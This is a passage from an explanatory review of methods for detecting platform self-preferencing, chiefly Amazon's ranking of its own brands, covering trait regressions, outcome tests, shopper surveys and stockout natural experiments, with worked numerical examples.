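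After adjusting for ratings and fulfilment, Amazon's backpacks received 17% fewer organic recommendations than other backpacks but more than twice as many sponsored ones. Dash and colleagues conclude that shoppers do not seek out Amazon's backpacks particularly often, while Amazon promotes them heavily. The 17% difference is statistically significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, so the true difference could be close to zero.

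Backpacks whose sellers used Amazon's warehouses and delivery had 1.3 times as many organic recommendations as other backpacks and 3.0 times as many sponsored ones. This relative advantage of 2.3 is nearly as large as the 2.5 for Amazon's own-brand backpacks. Amazon might favour sellers who buy its delivery services, but these sellers are probably also larger and more likely to advertise, which could explain the difference without favouritism. If so, ordinary differences in advertising might also explain the own-brand advantage.

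The paper ranks the traits by the size of their coefficients and finds own-brand status the most important overall. This ranking depends on the units used for each trait. Own-brand status can only be 0 or 1, but a product can have thousands of ratings. The coefficient for the number of ratings is only 0.003 for sponsored batteries, but if one unit is one rating, 1,000 more ratings multiply the expected count by e³, or about 20, a larger effect than that of own-brand status.

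The regression also leaves out price, stock, battery type, bids and whether anyone advertised the product. The 4,357 batteries without a sponsored slot are still in the data as zeros, so the multiplier of 15.5 combines two effects. Own-brand batteries were about five times as likely to appear in an ad (94% against 18%), and those that appeared did so more often. Dividing out the fivefold difference would reduce the adjusted advantage from 5.9 to about 1.2. This probably goes too far, because third-party products with good ratings and Amazon fulfilment are likely to advertise at a higher rate than the 18% average. The true advantage is probably between 1.2 and 5.9, and running the regression on only the 994 batteries that appeared in ads would narrow the range.

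### Comparing similar products in US search results

Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call the regression approach to search rankings "conditioning on observables". The auditor predicts each product's rank from its visible traits and adds an indicator for the platform's own products. Two products that are alike in everything that matters to shoppers should rank about equally, so any remaining effect of the indicator may reflect self-preferencing.

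In a 2023 paper, Farronato and colleagues adjusted for differences between products in the searches of 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US who had installed the Webmunk browser extension. The data covered 3,019 searches and 228,281 organic and sponsored results, and 594 of the searches returned at least one Amazon brand. The researchers numbered the products on each page from left to right and top to bottom. They compared products only within the same search, so a popular search term could not distort the result. They controlled for price, the number and average of customer ratings, delivery speed and fees, stock, and how closely the product's title matched the search.

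They also included an indicator for sponsored products, which gives a sense of scale. Amazon charges for sponsored placement, so the positions these products gained show roughly what a seller gets for advertising. The table shows how many positions higher, on average, each group ranked than it otherwise would have. The last row gives the increase in the chance of ranking in the top ten.

| Comparison | Own brand | Sponsored | Own brand as a share of sponsored |
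|---|---|---|---|
| Same search, no other controls | 6.2 | 7.1 | 87% |
| All controls | 3.8 | 6.6 | 59% |
| All controls, special rows excluded | 3.2 | 6.0 | 53% |
| All controls, only searches with an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 | 35% |
| All controls, chance of a top-ten place | 2.8 points | 9.8 points | 29% |

The controls reduced Amazon's advantage by more than a third, because its products were cheaper and had more reviews. The remaining advantage was equivalent to about 30% to 60% of the prominence of a sponsored product. To test whether a preference for familiar names explained it, the researchers added an indicator for 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Adidas. These brands gained 0.7 positions, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Amazon's advantage stayed the same.

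A gain of four positions matters a great deal near the top of the page but very little at position 60, because participants did not go past the first page in 72% of searches and saw only about half of the products on a full page. The top-ten measure is therefore the most useful. About 18% of all results were in the top ten, so an extra 2.8 percentage points is a modest but real increase.

The estimated gap can be much larger with other data and weaker controls. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* used more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites and found that Amazon's products ranked 24 positions higher on average after controlling for "rudimentary product characteristics". This advantage was large compared with those of 142 other popular brands.

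### Comparing Amazon Basics with close substitutes in Europe

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, used the same approach and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tracked 5,503 products daily on Amazon's German, French and British sites from May 2020 to January 2021. According to SISTRIX, which supplied the search data, the Journal of Marketing accepted a later version in 2025.

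They measured a product's organic visibility across the whole site, rather than its rank in particular searches. SISTRIX ran a million searches a day, without logging in. For each search, it multiplied the number of shoppers who make that search by the share who typically click on a result at the product's rank, then added up these scores across searches. For example, if 10,000 people search for "ski gloves" and 20% click on the first result, the first glove scores 2,000. If it also ranks fifth for "winter gloves", with 5,000 searches and a 4% click rate, it gains another 200. Dividing a product's total score by the total for all products gives its share of the site's visibility.

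Jürgensmeier and Skiera controlled for sales rank, price, number of reviews, product rating, seller rating and Prime delivery. To choose these controls, they started with the traits they could observe, matched them to the list of ranking factors that Amazon has to publish under EU rules, and asked 300 British shoppers what influences their choices. The shoppers most often named price (86%), product reviews (80%) and Prime delivery (58%), and only 9% mentioned whether a product was an Amazon brand.

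One study compared each product with itself. Several sellers often offer the same item, and the seller in the buy box changes. If search favours Amazon as a seller, the product should become more visible on days when Amazon holds the box. This comparison holds everything about the product fixed, including its design and reputation. In seven of eight samples, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The exception was French bestsellers, which were 4.9% more visible when Amazon was the seller. Eight tests at the 5% level have roughly a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result is weak evidence.

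The smaller samples can't rule out favouritism either. For 50 German battery products, the estimated increase in visibility was 24%, with a margin of error from about −11% to +73%. The three bestseller samples combined give a much narrower range, from about −4% to +8%. However, this study covers Amazon as a seller of any brand and doesn't address whether its own brands get special treatment.

The other study compared 749 products from Amazon's own brand, Amazon Basics, with 2,478 similar products from outside sellers, each available from a single seller. The researchers matched each Amazon Basics product with up to five of the outside sellers' products in the same narrow Amazon category, such as men's ski gloves. After adjustment, the Amazon Basics products were 46% less visible in organic results in France, 48% less in the UK and 50% less in Germany.

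Without adjustment, Amazon Basics products were only about 10% less visible in organic results than the comparison products. Adjustment widened the gap because they sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so the model predicted that they would rank much higher than they did. Their sponsored visibility was 2.9 times that of the comparison products. This matches the pattern in the Indian paired audits, although the 2.9 figure is not adjusted for bids or for who advertises. Jürgensmeier and Skiera conjecture that Amazon might hold its brands back in organic results to avoid the appearance of favouritism and make up for it with ads.

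The two teams studied different countries, years and sets of brands. The American data also covered the whole results page, while the European measure left out sponsored results. Jürgensmeier and Skiera controlled for sales, which Farronato and colleagues could not do.

### Controls that are effects of promotion

Controlling for sales allows for the good reason a shop has to rank popular products highly, but it can hide part of the advantage a platform gives its own products, because promotion also increases sales. Suppose an algorithm makes a glove's visibility proportional to the square root of its sales, with a 20% boost for the platform's own glove, and that sales rise in proportion to visibility. The boost brings more sales, which bring more visibility, until the platform's glove is 44% more visible than an identical rival. A regression that controls for sales will give an advantage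 of 20%, which is the boost in the algorithm, while one that does not will give 44%, which is the full effect of that boost on the glove's visibility relative to its rival.

Controlling for sales can make favoured products look neglected. Suppose the algorithm has no boost, but the platform advertises its glove so heavily that sales triple. If the algorithm gives little weight to sales from ads, the glove will be only as visible as its rival in the organic results. A regression that models visibility as proportional to the square root of sales will then show a 42% shortfall. This could explain part of the Amazon Basics result, given how heavily Amazon advertised those products, but it is speculative because outsiders do not know how much weight Amazon gives to sales from ads.

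Adjusting for the number of customer reviews can hide the effect of past favouritism. After adjusting for other traits, Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon's brands had 68% more reviews than other products. Some of those reviews may exist because Amazon showed the products more often.

Amazon's policies also affect seller ratings. When a buyer complains about the delivery of an order that Amazon shipped, Amazon may strike out the review, which then no longer counts towards the seller's score. It does not do this for sellers who ship their own orders. Dash and colleagues (2024) examined 4 million reviews of 4,000 sellers in India, the US, Germany and France. Amazon had struck out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for sellers using its fulfilment service. With those reviews restored, these sellers had lower ratings than sellers who shipped their own orders in all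 the countries except France. A regression that uses the published scores as a measure of quality, as the 2021 audit did, will therefore attribute some of the effect of Amazon's policy to seller quality.

An auditor can run the regression with and without the doubtful controls and report both results. Without them, the auditor is more likely to mistake genuine popularity for favouritism, and with them, to miss favouritism that works through sales. An advantage that appears in both results is harder to dismiss.

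### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

No regression can include every product trait. Farronato and colleagues note that they could not see click and purchase rates, which might justify the higher ranking of Amazon's brands. A later experiment by Farronato and colleagues found that some shoppers get more value from those brands. In simulations, Reimers and Waldfogel found that adjusting for observed traits becomes unreliable when a platform's products have unobserved qualities that affect demand.

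A sensitivity analysis measures how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In an ordinary linear regression, the error from leaving out a trait equals two numbers multiplied together:

error = (effect of the hidden trait on rank) × (difference in that trait between own-brand and other products)

With observed traits held equal, a hidden trait would fully explain Amazon's advantage of 3.8 positions in the US search data only if the gap in that trait between Amazon's brands and other products, multiplied by the trait's effect on position, equaled 3.8. If the hidden trait is click rate and Amazon's brands are half a standard deviation above similar products, a full standard deviation would have to be worth 7.7 positions, more than the 6.6 that sponsored products gain.

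Hidden product traits could account for the rest of Amazon's advantage, though the data don't show that they do. Adding all the controls for observed traits reduced the advantage by 2.3 positions and raised the share of the variation in rank that the model explained from 48.9% to 51.6%. If hidden traits reduced the advantage at the same rate, they would have to explain another 4.5 percentage points of the variation to remove it completely. That seems plausible because nearly half of the variation is still unexplained, and Amazon's ranking is known to use clicks and purchases.

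Jürgensmeier and Skiera examined which kind of hidden factor could overturn their finding of almost no favouritism. They added an invented variable to their bestseller data, representing a quality, such as reliable stock, that makes products more visible and in which Amazon is stronger. The estimated effect of Amazon being the seller fell from about +2% to −12%. When they made Amazon weaker in that quality instead, the estimate rose to +32%. The paper's text misstates the direction of the error, but the results show that only a hidden weakness of Amazon's could be concealing favouritism. They consider such a weakness unlikely, given Amazon's reputation for logistics and service.

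A hidden weakness is easier to imagine for own-brand products. For example, independent sellers might put more effort into writing titles that match popular searches. The invented variables also can't show how strong a real one would have to be, because the researchers built them partly from visibility, the outcome they were trying to explain.

The same reasoning applies to bids in the battery audit, where Amazon had a 3.4-fold advantage among products that appeared in ads. Suppose that Amazon bids high on all of its batteries. Let p be the share of advertised third-party batteries with equally high bids, and M the factor by which a high bid multiplies a product's sponsored recommendations. Bids alone would then give Amazon a relative advantage of M ÷ (1 + p(M − 1)). The table shows the minimum M needed for this advantage to reach 3.4.

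| Third-party advertisers with equally high bids | Effect of a high bid needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times as many recommendations |
| 10% | 4.6 times |
| 20% | 8.5 times |
| 30% or more | No effect is large enough |

An effect of 4.6 times is plausible because, in an auction, a seller who bids a cent more than a rival on a thousand similar pages may win the slot on all of them. Bids could therefore explain the whole remaining gap if few rivals matched Amazon's bids, but not if three in ten did. Amazon has the records that would settle this, including what, if anything, its retail business pays for its own ads. Researchers who study social media can avoid the problem by buying the ads themselves and bidding the same amount for each.

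## Whether the organic list is a fair reference

A paired audit relies on the assumption that the organic list reflects what shoppers want. If the list already favours the platform's brands, the comparison hides favouritism in the ads, and if it ranks those brands too low, an even-handed ad auction looks biased.

### Influences on the organic list

Ads can change the organic list on the page where they appear. When a shopper on a Duracell page clicks an ad for AmazonBasics batteries, the two products share a browsing session, and the "also viewed" row is based on shared sessions. Amazon could ignore sessions that began with an ad, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Ads also weaken the sales record of products that don't advertise. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* reports an experiment in which an unnamed shopping platform hid all search ads from 3% of its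 visitors. Comparing them with other visitors showed that ads took sales from organic listings.

Advertisers can exploit the link between advertising and organic ranking. *Learning to Advertise for Organic Traffic Maximization in E-Commerce Product Feeds* (2019) examines its effect on unpaid traffic. Some platforms may also want the link, because new products have no sales record to judge their quality by. *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings* reports a large experiment at JD.com, a Chinese online shop, in which using information about advertising to rank new products in the organic results benefited both shoppers and the company. An organic list built this way may serve shoppers better, but an auditor can't use it as an independent check on the ads.

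Position bias also lets a product keep an early advantage after whatever caused it is gone. This effect may be stronger in organic slots, since shoppers seem to find top organic listings more credible than sponsored ones, according to *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?*.

Finally, the platform decides how much each signal counts. Amazon stores and ships its own brands, so giving more weight to fast delivery would raise their rankings even if no rule mentioned brand. When Amazon's products fell about ten positions in October 2023, the reference list for every paired audit of search results changed. Even with identical ads, an audit that November would have found a larger gap between sponsored and organic results than one in September.

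### How a campaign can hide its own effect

Suppose a shop's own-brand batteries deserve 4% of the organic slots and start with that share. The shop gives them 20% of the sponsored slots every month. Shoppers make 60% of their clicks in the organic list and 40% in the sponsored one, and within each list they click every slot equally often. Each month, the algorithm sets the batteries' share of organic slots to their share of all clicks in the previous month. In month 2, their organic share is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20%, or 10.4%.

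| Month | Own-brand share of organic slots | Own-brand share of sponsored slots | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 20% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 14.2% | 20% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 16.5% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 17.9% | 20% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 18.8% | 20% | 1.2 |

An auditor who crawls the shop in month 1 finds a fivefold disparity. In month 6, the gap is small enough to be noise, even though the shop treats its ads the same way and shoppers see more own-brand batteries than before.

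If the campaign ends after month 6 and the own-brand share of the ads drops to 4%, the organic share in month 7 will still be about 19%. The auditor would then find own brands almost five times as common in the organic list as in the ads, and might conclude that the shop was limiting own brands in the ads.

Real algorithms also use signals that ads don't affect, which weakens the loop. If clicks determine only half of the organic share and lasting merits, which alone would give a 4% share, determine the rest, the organic share levels off at about 8.6%. The disparity then stays at about 2.3 to one, less than half its original size.

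A long campaign for a platform's own brands therefore tends to make a paired audit understate favouritism. This feedback can't explain why Amazon's share of the Indian battery ads was 12 times its organic share, since it would have narrowed that gap. But it makes a finding of no gap hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how long the ads have run. Crawling from a product's launch day would help, although a new product's organic position is based on very little evidence of demand.

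### Asking shoppers

A survey gives auditors a reference that doesn't depend on the platform's ranking. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) used one to audit Amazon's voice assistant. When a shopper asks for a product, Alexa names a single item and adds it to the cart, often with a short explanation such as "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result".

The researchers turned 1,000 product searches into spoken requests and played them to an Amazon Echo speaker in India. They ran each search on Amazon's desktop site at the same time, from the same Prime account, and ignored the ads in the results. Alexa chose the first organic result in only 32% of cases. Of the 251 products it described as "a top result", 47 were first in the desktop results and 66 were missing from the first page.

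They then chose 30 searches in which the two systems disagreed. Each of 100 participants chose between Alexa's product and the top desktop result for ten of these searches, based on title, price, average rating and number of ratings. Participants preferred the desktop result in 732 of the 1,000 judgements. It won at least 60% of the votes in 22 of the 30 searches, and Alexa's product did so in two.

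This supports the organic ranking, at least against Alexa's choices. The 1,000 judgements cover only 30 searches, so they are weaker evidence than judgements of 1,000 separate searches would be. Treating each search as one observation gives a margin of error of about 16 points around the 73%, which still leaves a clear majority. The result also applies only to searches where the two products differed. If the 30 searches were typical of those cases, shoppers would prefer the desktop product in about half of all searches, and in another third the two products would be the same.

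The survey has other limitations. About 72% of the participants were men, most were in their twenties, and none spent money. They never saw the second or third desktop result, so the survey can't show that Amazon had put the best product first. An auditor could adapt the method to a paired audit by showing people the top ad and the top organic result for the same search, in random order and without the "sponsored" label.

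A deeper problem is that the site shapes the preferences a survey measures. Participants in the Alexa study tended to favour well-known brands and high ratings backed by many reviews. Products collect reviews partly by ranking high, so some of the agreement between shoppers and the organic list may result from earlier rankings.

In another survey, Dash and colleagues measured how much the displayed information affects people's choice of seller. They asked people in India to choose among sellers of the same product. Some saw the page as Amazon presents it. For others, they hid the number of ratings each seller had, restored the bad reviews that Amazon had struck out, or did both. The table gives the share of first choices that went to Amazon's joint ventures.

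| | Amazon's published scores | Scores with struck-out reviews restored |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings shown | 54% | 29% |
| Number of ratings hidden | 15% | 7% |

None of these four figures is the true preference, since neither showing nor hiding the number of ratings is neutral. Restoring the reviews is easier to defend, since it treats sellers the same whether or not they use Amazon's delivery service. An auditor who relies on a survey should report how much the answer changes when the page changes.

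### Comparing sales at the same rank

Sales are a second way to check whether the organic list is fair. If a shop ranks its own batteries and a rival's equally high, it has in effect predicted that they will sell equally well. If its own products regularly sell less than others at the same rank, it was probably ranking them too high. Economists call this an outcome test and have used it to study discrimination in hiring and bail decisions. For example, if the women an employer hires outperform men with the same application score, the scores were too low for women.

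Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, applied the test to Spotify. The major record labels owned about 6% of Spotify in 2018, down from 18% ten years earlier, and independent labels feared that its playlists favoured the majors. The researchers studied New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new songs that Spotify's staff choose and rank separately for each country. A song keeps its rank for the whole week, so the rank reflects how well the staff expected it to do. The data covered 14,747 top-20 entries in 26 countries in 2017.

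The regression was

streams = β × rank + α₁ × independent label + α₂ × woman artist + country effect + error

where "streams" is the logarithm of a song's plays in that country after it joined the list. The coefficient α₁ shows how much better or worse independent songs did than major-label songs at the same rank. It came out at −0.962, while each step down the list was worth −0.488. Independent songs therefore performed like major-label songs ranked 0.962/0.488, or 1.97, places lower. The same calculation gives 1.40 places for songs by women. Spotify's staff seem to have favoured independent labels, the opposite of what those labels feared.

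The streaming data are coarse because Spotify publishes plays only for each country's 200 most popular songs of the day, and just over a third of the entries ever made that list.

The same regression can test a shop's organic list. Suppose an auditor who knows how many units each battery sells finds

ln(sales) = 6 − 0.1 × rank − 0.3 × own brand

At rank 3, another company's battery sells about 299 units, while the shop's own sells about 221. Another company's battery sells 221 units at rank 6, so the shop's own batteries sell about as well as other companies' batteries ranked three places lower.

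That figure understates the misplacement, because a high position itself brings sales. Aguiar and colleagues attribute about half of the link between rank and streams on Spotify to the exposure a high position gives, and the other half to the staff's skill at predicting hits. Only the second half reflects how much merit changes from one place to the next. If the same split holds for the batteries, merit falls by 0.05 per place instead of 0.1, and the shop's own batteries belong six places lower. For Spotify, the correction roughly doubles the advantage of independent songs, to about four places.

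### What else can change sales

Hidden product traits weaken the regressions in earlier audits. Outcome tests avoid this problem because the auditor only needs to know how well a product sells at its rank, not why it deserves that rank. But things other than merit can affect sales after the platform sets the rank.

In the Spotify data, major labels might have promoted their songs more heavily after release, which would make independent songs look overranked. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only plays from a song's week on the list, and separately adjusted for how many followers the other playlists carrying the song had. Neither check changed the result much, but promotion on radio or social media could still have affected it.

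Advertising creates the opposite problem on Amazon. Sponsored slots add to a product's sales without changing the organic rank it held that day. If Amazon advertises its own batteries heavily, they may sell as well as others at the same organic rank even though the ranking favours them. An auditor would need to separate out the sales that came through organic slots, which only Amazon can easily do.

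The test also takes customers' tastes as given. If listeners are prejudiced against songs by women and the staff rank those songs low for that reason, the test will find no bias.

A later study of Spotify, *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024), is consistent with the first. It reported that Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success warranted, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. The independent share of new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify pays the major labels for their music, so it may gain bargaining power if listeners depend less on those labels. A platform can therefore have a commercial reason to favour products it doesn't own.

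### Averages and borderline cases

Comparing average sales at the same rank can also find favouritism where none exists. Suppose a shop always puts the product it expects to sell best first, whoever makes it, and its predictions are correct. These are the results of two searches, with sales already adjusted for the effect of position:

| Search | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| "AA batteries" | Own brand, 105 sales | Rival, 100 sales |
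| "Camera batteries" | Rival, 200 sales | Own brand, 100 sales |

Both rankings are fair, but the own-brand product ranked first in one sold 105 units and the rival's product ranked first in the other sold 200. A test that compares products at equal ranks would therefore wrongly indicate that the shop favours itself. The sales differ because the own-brand product only narrowly beat the product below it, whereas the rival's won by a wide margin. Favouritism would show in how the shop ranks products that it expects to sell about equally well, but an average also includes products that won by wide margins.

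Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021) solve this in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* by comparing adjacent products in the same list. If a ranking is unbiased, the higher product should do at least as well on average as the one below it, whichever group's product is higher. In the example, 105 is more than 100 and 200 is more than 100, so the shop passes. It would fail if its own batteries in first place regularly sold less than the rivals' batteries right below them.

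Auditors need to adjust sales before this comparison, because the higher product benefits from its position. If each step down the list reduces sales by 5%, they should multiply the lower product's sales by about 1.05. They have to estimate the 5% from an experiment or from products that appear at several ranks.

Roth and colleagues tried the method on a LinkedIn system that scores people to decide whom to notify about a job. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man systematically had the better outcome. The researchers also inspected the scores, which outsiders normally can't see, and confirmed that the system underestimated men relative to women.

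Because of this caution, the test can miss a small bias. A shop that puts its own battery first whenever the expected sales are within 5% of a rival's may pass, because its own brand also wins some searches by a wide margin. Long lists reduce the problem because neighbouring products tend to be closer in quality. Roth and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only ranks, groups and outcomes has nothing else to test, so detecting smaller biases takes more information about the products.

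### When a ranking counts as biased

The tests so far assume that a fair ranking puts the bestselling products first. A shop might reasonably aim for something else, such as higher revenue for its sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel allow for this by defining a ranking as biased if another ranking could increase consumer surplus, seller surplus or both without reducing either. In their model, seller surplus is the sellers' total revenue.

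The table illustrates this with three batteries. "Appeal" is how much shoppers want a battery at its price, regardless of its position. The last column estimates how much each battery contributes to sellers' revenue (price × e^appeal).

| Battery | Price | Appeal | Revenue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 1.0 | 27 |
| B | $20 | 0.5 | 33 |
| C (own brand) | $10 | 0.4 | 15 |

In a shop with three products, the order A, B, C might be best for shoppers and B, A, C best for sellers. Neither order is biased, because a shop has to balance the interests of the two groups. Putting C first is biased, since moving it to the bottom would help both groups. The shop might still put C first if it keeps a larger share of the revenue from C.

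The model turns this into a ranking formula:

score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × own brand

If κ₁ is zero, the shop ranks purely for shoppers, and if κ₁ equals κ₂, it ranks for revenue. Any nonzero value of ψ is bias.

Reimers and Waldfogel do not claim that every biased ranking should be illegal, and they note that competition may limit how much a shop can bias its rankings. The definition counts only current prices and sales, so it leaves out any long-term effect on which products companies choose to make.

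### Results of the two tests

Reimers and Waldfogel used simulations to compare outcome tests with regressions on visible product traits. In each simulated shop, two traits affected sales, and the platform could see both but the auditor could see only one. The hidden trait was more common in the platform's own products in some simulations and less common in others. The trait regression correctly identified the direction of bias, or its absence, in 78% of cases, compared with 96% to 98% for the outcome test. The outcome test never found bias in the wrong direction and erred only by missing small biases.

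When the simulated platform was unbiased, the trait regression gave the correct result only 13% of the time. That is close to one in seven, the share of simulated settings in which hidden quality was unrelated to ownership. The success rates therefore depend on how often a platform's products differ in hidden ways, which nobody knows for a real shop. The outcome test also had ideal conditions, with accurate sales figures and the same position effect for every product. An established brand that shoppers look for by name may lose fewer sales at a low rank than an unknown one, which would distort the test.

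The researchers then ran both tests on three real datasets. They also estimated the full ranking formula for the two datasets with prices. The table shows how far each group was from the position it deserved, according to each method.

| Data | Group | Trait regression | Outcome test | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle Daily Deals, 2022 | Ebooks published by Amazon | 5.2 places too high | 42.9 too high | 23.6 too high |
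| Expedia hotel searches, 2013 | Chain hotels | 0.6 too low | 1.8 too low | 0.8 too low |
| Spotify's New Music Friday, 2017 | Major-label songs | 1.2 too high | 4.2 too low | – |

The Spotify results contradict each other, so an audit can find favouritism or its opposite depending on the method. The outcome test's figure is close to the four places implied by correcting the earlier study for exposure.

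The Kindle page is the closest of the three to a paired audit. Amazon selects and ranks the page's discounted ebooks, about 50 a day. Its own titles ranked higher on average than other publishers' books (17.5 against 26.5) but sold fewer copies during the promotion (about 64 against about 139). All three methods indicate that Amazon placed its titles too high.

Estimates of the distance vary widely. An outcome-test result of 42.9 places can't be literally true, because it would put the average Amazon title at about rank 60 on a list of 50. It is better read as evidence that most of these books belonged near the bottom. The sales figures are also estimates, based on Amazon's bestseller rankings, and may not count borrowed copies accurately. This matters because almost all of Amazon's titles can be borrowed through Kindle Unlimited, its ebook subscription.

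In the full model, the bias cost shoppers 3.3% of their surplus and sellers 5.3% of their revenue. For Expedia, both losses were below 0.3%. Reimers and Waldfogel present these numbers mainly to illustrate the method. In their March 2024 revision, they repeated the simulations with five times as many runs as in the October 2023 version and found the same success rates.

The Kindle result matters for paired audits because it suggests that a list without paid slots can still favour the platform. An outcome test could also help settle the dispute over Amazon Basics, whose products were about half as visible in organic results in Europe as their traits predicted. If these products sold more than others at the same rank, that would suggest Amazon was ranking them too low.

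Running the test on a shop's organic results requires sales figures for each product, which outsiders rarely have. Reimers and Waldfogel argue that regulators could easily obtain these figures, but are unsure whether the access that the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers covers self-preferencing.

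## Natural and randomised experiments on shopping sites

An experiment changes one factor and holds the rest constant, so it avoids the hidden differences between products that can bias a regression. Suppose a battery is recommended on 70 of 100 product pages. Amazon then runs out of it, leaving only outside sellers, and the count falls to 60. The battery's design, reputation and reviews haven't changed, so they can't explain the fall. A change across the whole category could, but if the count for similar batteries that kept their sellers fell only from 70 to 68, the loss of Amazon as a seller accounts for a fall of about eight pages. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences.

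Two scraped lists don't allow it, because organic and sponsored results differ in several ways at once.

In a natural experiment, an outside event causes the change, and the researcher has to argue that the event affected the outcome only through that change. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who experiences the change, so the groups are similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. The margin of error accounts for any remaining chance differences.

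### When Amazon runs out of stock

Chen and Tsai (2024), in *Steering via algorithmic recommendations*, used stockouts on Amazon.com as a natural experiment. They studied "Frequently Bought Together", an organic box that recommends up to two products to buy with the one on the page. Amazon and outside sellers often offer the identical item on the same page, so shoppers can still buy it when Amazon runs out. The researchers found that an item was 8 percentage points less likely to appear in another product's box when Amazon was out of stock.

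The working paper, *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations* (Chen and Tsai, 2021), describes the design in full. The researchers recorded the boxes of 6.7 million products, nearly everything on the site with at least 100 customer reviews, in five rounds between December 2019 and February 2020. Amazon's own offer appeared or disappeared for about 2% of the products in that time. For every pair of products in which one recommended the other at least once, they estimated

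recommended = θ × Amazon sells the item + γ × ln(sales) + η × ln(price) + pair effect + category-and-day effect

"Recommended" is 1 if the box on the first product's page contained the second product in that round, and 0 otherwise. The pair effect absorbs everything constant about the two products, such as how well they go together, and the category-and-day effect absorbs changes that affect the whole category. The coefficient θ measures the change in "Recommended" when Amazon itself sells the item, and its estimated value is 0.080.

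About half of the pairs had the recommendation in all five rounds, and the rest had it in one to four. The average rate was therefore between 60% and 90%, so a fall of 8 percentage points means losing roughly a tenth of the recommendations. A 20% price rise lowered the chance of a recommendation by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Comparing different products would have suggested a far larger advantage. Products that Amazon sold received 2.34 recommendations on average, while the rest received 0.79. Much of that gap reflects popularity, and adjusting for price and sales reduced it to about 24%.

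### Why a stockout might change a recommendation

Chen and Tsai attribute the result to how Amazon earns money. Amazon keeps all the revenue from its own sales but collects a commission of around 15% on sales by outside sellers. On pages it shares with other sellers, Amazon held the default purchase button about 64% of the time, so it kept roughly 70% of the revenue from those pages (64% plus 15% of the remaining 36%).

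In their example, Amazon has one recommendation slot and two $10 products to choose from. Amazon and others sell the first, which shoppers would buy 5% of the time. Only outside sellers offer the second, which shoppers would buy 20% of the time. Amazon earns 70% of the price when it makes the sale and 15% when an outside seller does. Recommending the first product earns Amazon 5% × 70% × $10, or 35 cents, and recommending the second earns 20% × 15% × $10, or 30 cents. Amazon earns more by recommending the first, although shoppers are four times as likely to buy the second. If Amazon runs out of the first product, recommending it earns only 7.5 cents, so Amazon does better to recommend the second.

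The example assumes that the goods cost Amazon nothing. If Amazon paid $7 for each item, its own sales would earn $3 and its commission on other sales would still be $1.50. The first product would then earn about 12 cents per recommendation and the second 30 cents, so Amazon would recommend the one that shoppers prefer. It would favour the first only if shoppers were less than about 1.6 times as likely to buy the second as the first. The incentive remains under realistic costs, but it is weaker than the example suggests.

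If managers include profit in the algorithm's goal, the algorithm can learn to recommend what Amazon sells even if nobody at Amazon intends it to.

Several findings fit the explanation. The effect was larger on popular products' pages, where a recommendation reaches more people, and in categories where recommendations appeared to generate more sales. It was zero on pages that never filled both slots. Chen and Tsai take the unfilled slots as a sign that recommendations there were less valuable. Amazon's item also doesn't have to displace another when a slot is empty.

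### Rival explanations for the stockout result

A stockout can change more than Amazon's earnings, so the researchers tested other reasons why a shop might drop the recommendation:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining sellers charge more, or add shipping fees | Add $37.87 to their prices during stockouts | Effect remained |
| The item is less popular without Amazon's offer | Double its recorded sales while Amazon sells it | Effect remained |
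| Amazon prefers items that it can ship together | Look only at items with a seller who uses Amazon's warehouses | 6.5 points, against 8.4 for other items |
| The two products no longer go together | Look at stockouts of the product on the page instead of the recommended one | 0.1 points |
| Losing any seller has this effect | Look at the arrival and departure of outside sellers | Negligible |

The first two tests are severe because the added $37.87 was more than the products' average price of $34, and only one in a thousand sellers who shipped their own orders charged that much for delivery.

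The shipping test is weaker. A suggestion to buy two items together is more useful if both can arrive in one parcel, and Amazon can usually arrange that for its own stock and for goods that outside sellers keep in its warehouses. If this convenience explained the whole effect, the effect should vanish for items whose other sellers use those warehouses, but it shrank by less than a quarter. However, the researchers' records of seller types did not update in real time, so they could not confirm that such a seller still had the item during the stockout. Some of the 6.5 points may come from pages where only sellers who ship their own orders remained.

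Low stock is another possible reason. If Amazon has sold out, other sellers may be about to, and a shop has reason to avoid recommending an item that may soon be unavailable. Chen and Tsai reply that losing an outside seller made no difference, but that test mostly covers pages where other stock was still available. They also infer stockouts from the absence of an Amazon offer, but Amazon may sometimes stop selling a product deliberately, for instance because it loses money, and drop the recommendation for the same reason. Prices and sales were fairly smooth before the absences, and most absences were temporary, so deliberate withdrawal probably explains few of them.

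The researchers also estimated how much a recommendation strengthened the link between the two products' sales. The gain was 50% to 85% larger when only outside sellers sold the recommended item, as if those items had to be better to be recommended. This resembles an outcome test and supports the idea that the box favours Amazon's items. But unlike the stockout design, it compares different products, so differences between them could explain some of the gap.

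### Amazon as a seller and Amazon as a brand

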